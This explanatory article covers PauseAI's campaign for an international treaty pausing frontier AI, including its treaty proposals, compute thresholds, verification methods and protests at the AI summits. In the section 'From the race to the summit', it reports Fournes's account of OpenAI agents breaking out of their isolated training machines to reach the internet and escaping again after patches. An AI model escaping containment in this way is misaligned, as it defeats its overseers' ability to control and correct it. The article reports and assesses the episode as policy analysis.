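# PauseAI's strategy of an international AI pause agreed at AI safety summits

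## Why PauseAI wants governments to agree a pause together

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to stop the training of more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to spend at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause. Meindertsma put his job on hold to organise a campaign. The campaign began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

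Meindertsma now chairs the board. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French chapter, Pause IA, took over as chief executive around December 2025. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 post by Matilda da Rui and Fournes, describes a federation of more than fifteen national groups. The groups run their own campaigns but share a mission and a message, and the central organisation can revoke their licence to use the name. By then the whole operation had cost under $600,000 over three years. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore, with its own approach. It registered in California in January 2024, three weeks before the Dutch foundation behind the international group was established. The international group's website still lists it among the national organisations, and a commenter on the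 post doubted that the public would ever tell the two apart.

PauseAI's proposed pause has no fixed end date. Its public statement asks governments for a treaty banning the training of the strongest general-purpose AI models "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. The pause would be permanent if researchers never solved the safety problem. In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers had taken it as a prediction that researchers would soon solve that problem.

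PauseAI long hoped to get its treaty at the AI summits, a series of meetings between governments that AI companies and researchers also attend. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed, and Geneva is to host the next in June 2027. Governments at these summits sign declarations, which are political statements of what they think or intend and don't legally bind them as a treaty would. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* called the Bletchley Declaration "an important first step, yet it is far from enough", and asked for a binding treaty to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

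### From the race to the summit

The argument starts from the fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Fournes thinks disaster is likely, but the argument requires only that the damage could be irreversible and that nobody can yet show such systems would stay under control. In PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), he described AI agents in training at OpenAI that summer breaking out of the machines that should have isolated them and reaching the internet. He says OpenAI halted training for about two days, patched the flaws the agents had exploited, and resumed with the same agents, which got out again within ten days. He objects that the engineers fixed the software but did not change the agents' aims. The episode is good evidence that containment can fail and that a company in a hurry restarts quickly, but weaker evidence that a system could defeat a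 determined effort to shut it down.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists rivalry first among the reasons companies keep developing AI despite the danger. The company with the best model can charge far more for it than its competitors can for theirs, and a country in the lead expects wealth and strategic power. PauseAI argues that people inside the laboratories tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities. Politicians who understand the risks may still refuse to slow the industry at home. The group also says that people generally underestimate how fast AI is improving and find it hard to take in how bad things could get. Better information on these points would not end the rivalry, because each competitor would still lose by stopping while the others went on, even if all of them might prefer that everyone stopped.

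That is why PauseAI, in an older version of the same page, did not expect any single company or country to pause. OpenAI's two days in July are consistent with the idea that a company may stop alone, but not for long. Some people who take the danger just as seriously think a lone pause could do more. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading laboratory stop and resume only if the others fail to follow. He was answering *Against SURA*, in which Alexander (2026) objected to companies stopping with no plan for a race that continues without them. Alexander thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival. Irving's plan also aims to make others stop, so the two disagree more about how to start than about the goal.

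If the pause has to cover everyone, it needs a treaty that can bind everyone. Leaders who do not know about the danger may only need to be told. But da Rui and Fournes also describe leaders who know the danger and keep racing because they think the race is inevitable, and others who are willing to gamble. Under a treaty, those who think the race is inevitable would have their rivals' promise to stop too, and those willing to gamble would be obliged to stop even though they would never choose to. The treaty has to cover many countries, because otherwise companies could train the banned systems in a country that had not signed.

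In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, PauseAI argues that countries must meet in person to negotiate a treaty, and concludes, "The only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." This gave a handful of volunteers with no money an achievable first aim, because they needed to persuade only one government to host a meeting, rather than win over every government. Britain announced the Bletchley summit within weeks of the group's first protest, though the timing does not show that the protest had any influence. PauseAI says that treaties similarly often begin with a small group of countries, and others join later.

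States can also reach a treaty by negotiating through the United Nations, or two of them can make a deal and invite the rest, so it is an overstatement to call a summit the only route. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* makes the milder claim that states often start and sign treaties at summits, and supports it with examples.

### The treaties PauseAI cites

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover. They gave up a profitable product worldwide because scientists warned of a harm that nobody could see from the ground. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave hesitant governments a reason to sign. But the big manufacturers could make money selling other substances that did most of what CFCs did, whereas AI companies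 compete on building the most capable system and have no substitute for it.

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals such as PCBs, dioxins and DDT that build up in living things and travel long distances through air and water. No country could keep them out by acting alone, and PauseAI's reasoning about AI is similar. The convention's members can add chemicals to the list as evidence comes in, and a pause treaty would need a similar power because the systems it covers will change. Agreement was easier than it would be for AI, since many rich countries had already banned the worst of these chemicals at home. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A pollution treaty can still achieve much without the United States, but a pause on frontier AI could not, because so many of the leading companies are there.

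The ban on blinding laser weapons, a 1995 protocol to a United Nations convention on conventional arms, is the closest match in timing. States prohibited lasers built to blind people permanently before armies had brought them into general use, and PauseAI wants governments to act as early on AI. But blinding lasers were a narrow type of weapon with modest military value, and armies kept the lasers they use for aiming and measuring distance. The protocol also has no inspection system. More powerful general AI would be useful to almost every part of an economy and an army, so the temptation to cheat would be far greater, and a promise to pause would mean little unless each party could check on the others.

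These cases support the claim that states can ban a technology by treaty, sometimes early and at some cost to industry. They offer less support for the claim about summits, because diplomats adopted all three texts at conferences called to adopt or revise a treaty. The Montreal text built on a framework convention of 1985, and the Stockholm text followed more than two years of talks under the United Nations Environment Programme. No government has given an AI summit a mandate to adopt or revise a treaty, so PauseAI was asking for both a meeting and a decision to negotiate there.

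### A pause through the chip supply chain

On its website, PauseAI also describes a route to a pause that needs far fewer parties to agree. It writes that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use to train AI, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and that TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch firm ASML. If any one of these firms stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too. Campaigners could therefore press one company, or one government with power over it.

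About 25 people joined a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025 to urge ASML and the Dutch government to act. The group wanted the government to let ASML supply only customers who bind themselves to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), accept checks by an independent regulator, and demand the same of their own business customers. It noted that ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia on security grounds and has built remote shutdown into its equipment.

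The three firms are not equally good targets for pressure. A halt at Nvidia would not stop Google, which trains its models on chips of its own design, whereas no other company can make ASML's most advanced machines. Even a halt at ASML would work slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. It would limit the growth of computing power long before it stopped a training run. The Amsterdam demands also presuppose a moratorium for customers to join and a body to inspect them, which is most of a treaty. PauseAI seems to have seen the connection, since it hoped in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* that coverage of the protest would convey "the feasibility of a global treaty". Control of the chip supply looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

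### What a movement can supply

Neither route explains why a government would want to take it. The early *Theory of Change* said that politicians lacked information and a real feel for the danger, and that volunteers would supply both through protests, emails and meetings. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes argued instead that many politicians had heard the argument, and some accepted it, but they had nothing to gain by acting on it. They list five conditions for a pause and say which of them a movement can help to meet.

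| Condition for a pause | Who mainly supplies it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate so visible that signing a treaty rewards leaders instead of costing them | The movement |
| Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | The movement |
| A technical and governance framework ready for use | Experts and policy organisations |
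| The capacity to turn a sudden opening into political action | The movement |

Their main example is a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, at a conference PauseAI held there in February 2026. She agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. The authors reason that a better briefing would not have helped her, because she already agreed. She lacked voters organised around the issue, whom a politician can see and count. Fournes compares her situation with that of the fund managers he knew when he worked in finance. A manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who loses alone goes out of business, so few want to act early, even when they are right.

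One politician's remark, reported by the group that wants to build the constituency, is weak evidence for a general rule, and Fournes has since narrowed the rule. When a reader brought up the American government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model, he conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure. But he maintains that nothing in their ordinary incentives pushes them towards a lasting international pause, which would constrain both a powerful industry and their own hopes of supremacy. He added that if one executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. He and da Rui make a similar argument about the moratorium on human cloning, which governments reached without much of a movement behind it. They expect diplomacy alone to fail for AI because far more money and power are at stake.

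PauseAI's reach falls furthest short of its plan on the condition about major powers. It had no organised presence in Asia when the two wrote, and a separate organisation runs the campaigning under its name in the United States. It could press European governments and hope that one of them would act as a convening government, inviting other states to negotiate and hosting the talks.

In this account, timing matters as much as numbers. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, one event brings far more people into a cause than usual and briefly makes politically impossible goals achievable, but only a movement that already exists can use it. Fournes believed one had come in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by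 2030. Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon had left the public with no idea what to do about it. Fournes told supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and legislators. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and Britain to convene a "pause treaty summit".

PauseAI still publicly asks for a treaty, but Fournes now calls the constituency of voters who understand catastrophic risk the "real product" of its work. He argues that these voters would also help to pass other measures, such as an international AI agency or firm limits on dangerous capabilities. He keeps the single demand because a movement needs something simple to unite around, and because a precise demand is harder for opponents to capture. He and da Rui write that the group would back a better means of preventing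 catastrophe if one appeared. PauseAI spends most of its daily effort training organisers who can train others, founding local groups, and getting citizens to write to their representatives.

The summit is now one of several possible venues. Da Rui and Fournes cite Bletchley Park mainly as an example of what a convening government can do. In February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to ask the European Union to open treaty negotiations. Pause IA and another group, Stop The AI Race, called a march in Paris for 14 November, which was to run from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). According to the notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, the date was chosen because Trump was due in China four days later for a meeting of the Asia-Pacific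 economies, where he would see Xi.

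## What the proposed treaty would require

PauseAI publishes its treaty proposal on its website and has revised it several times. In the 9 October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) called a treaty the primary goal of the AI summits and said that every member of the United Nations must sign it. Governments would forbid the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developer could guarantee its safety. In the 4 February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) still wanted the summits to end in a treaty, but wrote that they had produced nothing legally binding and that ordinary treaty-making is slow and prone to vetoes. It asked for a new, fast process that involves both the United States and China and that no single country can veto, and it wanted all countries to accept the result.

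These demands are hard to meet together. Under the 2024 wording, any of 193 governments could have blocked the treaty by refusing to sign. Majority voting removes the veto over the text, but a government that loses the vote can still stay out. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If a pause cannot work without the United States and China, each of them has a veto in practice. Negotiating quickly is difficult even with two parties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that the 1991 START nuclear arms treaty followed nine years of negotiation.

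PauseAI Germany entered a demand titled *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) in the German parliament's lobby register in January 2026. The demand asks the German government to work for an agreement through the European Union and the United Nations, and doesn't mention the summits.

### The agency and its powers

The proposal would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. By April 2026 PauseAI (2026) was calling it the AI Safety Agency. The new agency would have to approve any training run above a certain size. It would also have to approve each deployment, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. The treaty would also require oversight during training, and PauseAI warns against relying on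 tests alone.

This agency would have more power than the IAEA, on which it is modeled. The IAEA's inspectors compare the nuclear material a state has declared with what they find, but the state licenses its own reactors. PauseAI's agency would license individual projects, most of them at private companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, credits the IAEA with uncovering undeclared enrichment in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. PauseAI writes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that economic sanctions may be enough if a country does not comply with the pause, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

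The treaty would allow training of general AI systems above its limits only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Nobody can give that guarantee now, so the rule would effectively be a ban from the first day. (*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which a pause would start only once a named body found the risks unacceptable.) PauseAI's national groups have since described a less strict test. PauseAI Germany would lift the ban given broad scientific consensus that development is safe and strong public approval, and the British group asks for "clear consensus" in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*. Scientists could reach a consensus without proof of safety, but somebody would have to decide when they had reached it.

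The treaty would keep even a safe system under democratic control, because PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for one company or country. In the April 2026 version, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values its developers gave it. This gives smaller countries a reason to join, since they would gain a say over a technology they cannot build. Their influence would depend on how large the coalition had to be. If a few countries were enough, they could withhold the benefits from everyone else, but if it took most of the world, the leading powers would rarely be blocked.

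The proposal exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but does not define it. PauseAI feared that companies would stretch any definition, so the proposal uses numerical limits instead. A very large model built for a single scientific purpose could therefore count as general.

### Where the limits fall

In the February 2025 version, a model counts as general if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer), or if its developer expects it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The October 2024 version had the same limits on parameters and computation, but compared capabilities with GPT-4 instead of using an exam score. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, so PauseAI's change made the capability threshold measurable and kept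 it at about the same level.

Two rules of thumb show how the size and computation limits relate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation use roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, then:

Training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Setting this equal to 10^25 gives a threshold of about 290 billion parameters, above which a model crosses the computation limit. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the limit. Smaller models can also cross it if they are trained on more text, and one with 100 billion parameters would do so after about 17 trillion tokens. The parameter limit matters mainly for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that used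 30 billion for each token could be trained on 15 trillion tokens with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the computation limit.

The threshold for agency approval is far lower. PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters, which by the same formula means about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so one chip could train such a model in three and a half days. The agency would therefore have to review projects small enough for students to run. PauseAI offers the figure only as an example, and a working treaty would need a much higher one.

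### How long the limits would last

A fixed limit weakens as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year from now, and a developer could train an equally capable model without approaching the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows what these estimates imply.

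| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year for what took 10^25 | Time until what took 10^26 needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7 months |

The right-hand column matters because companies have already passed PauseAI's computation limit. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. At the sixfold rate, developers could match such a model about nine months later without exceeding the limit. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI has not published the figure. An agency would need the developer's records to know whether a model exceeded the limit.

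Developers can also make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it work for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes such methods as a loophole in training limits because they need no further training computation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if dangerous systems already exist, rules would have to cover how people run them. PauseAI's agency would control deployment, but a company can do a great deal with a model internally before asking to release it.

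*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the largest efficiency gains went to developers who were also scaling up their computation, while smaller developers gained much less. If so, a treaty that capped computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a small secret project could not count on a sixfold gain every year. The limits would then remain effective for longer, but they would still need regular revision.

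### What it would take to keep up

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the computation limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. If the computation required fell sixfold each year, a panel that met annually would cut the limit from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^24 at its first meeting and to 2.8 × 10^23 at its second. Each cut would bring more developers under the ban.

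PauseAI's limit on capability is meant to catch models that are small but dangerous. The group admits that enforcing it is "tricky", because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The limit's exam score, 86% on MMLU, is also out of date. Many models now beat it, including some that anyone can download, so the treaty would forbid companies to train models like those people already have on their own computers. Ho and colleagues found that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within years or even months, and they combined 38 of them into a single scale. A scale like that would give the panel a better measure of capability than any one exam.

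PauseAI would also restrict the publication of more efficient methods for training and running models. In *Building the Pause Button* it compares this with the ban on child pornography, and in 2026 it cited limits on publishing dangerous biology research. But a faster training method has many legitimate uses, including in the medical systems that the treaty exempts. A ban would deny such methods to universities and small firms, while companies would go on using the ones they had discovered and kept secret. PauseAI also supports pausing relevant algorithmic improvements because the stakes are so high, though it concedes that software is harder to trace than hardware.

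"At some point, we should no longer allow hardware to become more capable," PauseAI writes in *Implementing a Pause internationally*. It would consider limits on lithography, chip design, and photonic and quantum computing. One reason is that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy sixteen times as much computing power at the end, and developers could jump ahead as soon as governments lifted the pause. A hardware freeze would hurt everyone who benefits from faster computers, from hospitals to weather forecasters. It would also leave most of the problem in place if used alone, because hardware improving at that pace gains only about 30% a year, much less than algorithms.

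### Checking that countries comply

PauseAI lists ten methods of verification and gives a weakness for nearly all of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) group verification methods by three tasks: monitoring chips known to inspectors, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to keep working even as dangerous models come to need less computation, but think finding hidden chips will become impossible.

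To monitor known chips, inspectors would visit data centres and AI developers, and the chips would report how they were being used. Governments could begin data centre inspections now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though these take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously. The technology for chips to report their own use is less ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that software licences which cut a chip off after a set amount of work could be available within a year, but that a well-resourced owner could tamper with them. Tamper-proof modules need several more years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues also doubt that limiting the connections between chips would work for long, since Google DeepMind has shown that developers can spread training across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. As a last resort, inspectors can cut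 the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable, but this would also stop permitted work.

New chips are easier to follow because they come through a narrow supply chain, which PauseAI also sees as a route to a pause. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could count the processors leaving those factories, then follow the chips using customs records, bank transactions and location tracking.

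Hidden chips would be the hardest to monitor. Whistleblowers may report them, and large sites show up in satellite images and electricity use. Scher compares the power draw of one H100 with that of an average home. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out. This gap is serious because 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. The research group Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities and had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. If countries could reliably track new chips, inspectors would have to find hidden ones only once, when a country joined.

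MIRI's plan is stricter than PauseAI's. It would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and set its upper limit at 10^24, a tenth of PauseAI's. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the coalition's technical body could pause a run that alarmed it. The draft that Scher presented in August 2025 would require countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than about eight H100s. Eight H100s would need ten years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, but after three years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, they could train an equally capable one in 17 days.

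MIRI would ban research that leads towards superintelligence as well as large training runs. The research ban has a precedent in American law, which has treated some ideas about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone has them. But Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A government can count a rival's chips to check compliance, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and may need only a small cluster to test it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI judges the whole package technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it.

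## The protests around the summits and what the summits produced

PauseAI's first goal was to persuade one government to host a summit. PauseAI writes that Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit "just 5 weeks" after the group's first protest. That roughly fits the dates, since Meindertsma founded the group in May 2023 and the government announced the summit on 7 June. The gap can't have been much longer than five weeks and may have been shorter.

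By then the government had plenty of other reasons to act. It had promised £100 million in April, before PauseAI existed, for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google to talk freely about the dangers. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Six days later hundreds of AI scientists and executives published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, and announced the summit during a visit to Washington.

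PauseAI protested in Brussels outside an American company's office. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that only two people came to the first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. According to Jones, in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, they set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

A protest of this size may have added a little to the impression that the public was worried. To support a stronger claim, PauseAI would need a minister who remembered the protest or a government document that mentioned it, but its only evidence is the interval between the protest and the summit announcement. Sunak would probably have announced the same summit without the protest outside Microsoft's office. Hosting was also easy for Britain because it didn't require asking any company to stop anything, and PauseAI's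 next request would be much harder to grant.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

PauseAI called an international protest for 21 October 2023, eleven days before the summit opened. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) named eight cities in eight countries, from San Francisco to Melbourne, and predicted the largest protest yet for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", but gave no target for turnout. The protesters wanted a ban on building superintelligence, with rules and hardware restrictions that would apply before training began, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. They asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth.

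On 1 November the group took its protest to Bletchley Park. PauseAI (2023) now called for "an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development", which would have covered research as well as training. The protesters were a long way from the delegates. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences, road blocks, and police on bikes, horses and foot, and wrote that she couldn't get close enough to see the grass.

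Britain had already rejected the demand. PauseAI quotes Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, as saying that a pause "now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". Sunak told reporters at Bletchley that it was important not to be alarmist. Meindertsma praised Britain for its leadership but saw no sense of urgency. He said that in 2020 forecasters had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that by late 2023 their average prediction was 2026. Anyone who believed the newer forecast had little reason to welcome a process that might take a decade to reach a treaty.

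The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed along with the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm and that people might have trouble controlling it. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the declaration called on developers to submit their most capable models for safety testing. The United States and Britain each announced an AI safety institute, and an international panel of experts began work on a report about the science of AI safety.

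None of this limited what a company could train, and the governments set no date to negotiate such a limit. A pause treaty would still need much of what they started, because its agency would have to test models and its members would have to agree on the dangers. But governments can also treat testing as a substitute for a pause, since a minister asked what the government is doing can point to an institute that examines new models.

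### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. For months PauseAI knew only that it would be a "virtual mini summit", and some ministers were not planning to attend. When it protested on 13 May, the group therefore asked ministers to attend and to start negotiating a treaty towards a pause. An early draft of PauseAI's protest page (2024) repeated the demands from the previous October almost word for word.

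Protests took place in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, *Time*). About 20 people stood outside the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology in London. One of them, the freelance writer Tara Steele, had seen demand for her work fall since ChatGPT appeared, but came mainly because she feared what later models might do. Gordon describes the protesters as willing to let development continue if companies allowed thorough safety tests first, which is a weaker condition than the guarantee of safety in PauseAI's written proposal.

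The hosts of the Seoul summit moved the series away from the subject PauseAI cared about. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the meeting by adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The leaders met by video, and only the ministers met in Seoul the next day. The hosts invited China to the ministers' session but not to the leaders'. PauseAI's case for summits depends on countries meeting to negotiate, but the leaders of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a pause, were not on the same video call.

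Sixteen companies, including most of the leading AI developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was the closest any summit came to a pause. However, the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with some outside advice, and judge whether a model had crossed them. Nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. PauseAI objected that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments.

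Governments promised less. Ministers from 27 countries, not including China, signed a statement agreeing to work out when a model's risks would count as severe. A conditional treaty would need a shared threshold of that kind to trigger a pause, but the ministers attached no consequence to crossing it. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. CSIS considers the network and the spread of institutes to Japan, South Korea and Canada a substantive result. PauseAI had already judged the Bletchley Declaration far from enough, and Seoul added no binding terms.

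The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. China was again absent, although it had recently announced its own institute, and PauseAI called its absence a missed opportunity. Britain's institute held a conference in San Francisco over the same days to help companies write their safety frameworks. PauseAI speculated that officials had arranged both events because they were disappointed with France's plans for the third summit.

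### Paris, February 2025

France had agreed to hold its summit in November 2024, then postponed it to February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. PauseAI complained that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed "alarmist discourse" about AI and compared fears about AI to those about the Y2K bug, the computer fault that many people had expected to cause chaos at the start of 2000.

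PauseAI responded with its most widespread protest up to then. *Next International Protest* lists eighteen cities in sixteen countries between 7 and 11 February, including Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména, although PauseAI had not yet settled the details for Zürich and Milan. Its demands were more modest than before. It asked the organisers to make safety the focus of the summit, and asked delegates to work on treaties against existential risks and on bodies to enforce them. It mentioned a pause only when describing its own mission.

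The London group was blunter. Jones reports that around 20 people gathered in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February and called for an "AI Pause Treaty". Joseph Miller, one of the organisers, hoped Britain would take the lead because it had the largest AI safety institute in the world, but the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend the Paris summit.

The summit ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. According to the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, participants from more than 100 countries met, and the statement's aims are to serve the public interest, narrow digital divides and advance the United Nations' development goals. The statement contains no limit on AI training. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

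The two governments refused to sign for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. British ministers might have signed a firmer text. Vance's objection was a much bigger problem for PauseAI, because a government that would not sign a non-binding statement about inclusive AI was very unlikely to sign a treaty that stopped its own companies.

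Under the Seoul commitments, companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. But according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit's programme included no follow-up with them. RUSI called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the new emphasis on "action" as a turn towards getting people to use AI.

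### New Delhi, February 2026

For the fourth summit, PauseAI relied on letters and signatures. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) offered a tool that drafted emails to the people who shape a country's position on AI, so that supporters could send one in about a minute. It covered thirteen countries, including Nigeria and Serbia, and a German version was still in preparation. The group's international petition had 1,000 signatures four days before the summit opened, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026), compared with more than 30,000 for the 2023 open letter.

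PauseAI's three requests were for independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful systems, international oversight with real enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries. It did not request a pause. The group feared that safety would disappear from the agenda altogether, so it was trying to restore the attention to safety that it had taken for granted at Bletchley.

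PauseAI's German branch found more prominent support. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that 153 professors signed the group's appeal for an AI safety agreement before the summit, including Peter Scholze, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Such an appeal helps build agreement among elites, which da Rui and Fournes expect experts to supply, but it does little to show politicians that voters care.

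The Indian hosts had other priorities for the summit, which India's Press Information Bureau presented as the first global AI summit in the Global South, organised around "People, Planet and Progress". More than 100 countries took part in the summit's working groups. The Indian government described AI as a national tool for widening access and inclusion, and governments with that aim are likely to worry more about being left out of AI than about its most powerful forms. PauseAI could have offered them the veto that its treaty proposal gives to coalitions of smaller countries, but it left that out of its requests for New Delhi.

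The summit again produced voluntary pledges from governments and companies. JURIST, a legal news service, reported in *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) that human rights groups complained nobody could enforce the participants' promises. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the event "promises little more than spectacle". These critics were concerned about predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. They have little in common with PauseAI on extinction, but they made the same criticism of the summits.

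### Taking the demand to companies and governments

On 23 February, three days after the summit closed, PauseAI (2026) called supporters to an hour-long demonstration outside the European Parliament, after the group's conference inside. Five days later, more than 300 people marched through London past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. PauseAI (2026) described this as a first step towards binding international regulation, and called the march the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI.

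London is the city where the group's turnout is easiest to follow over time.

| London protest | People | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
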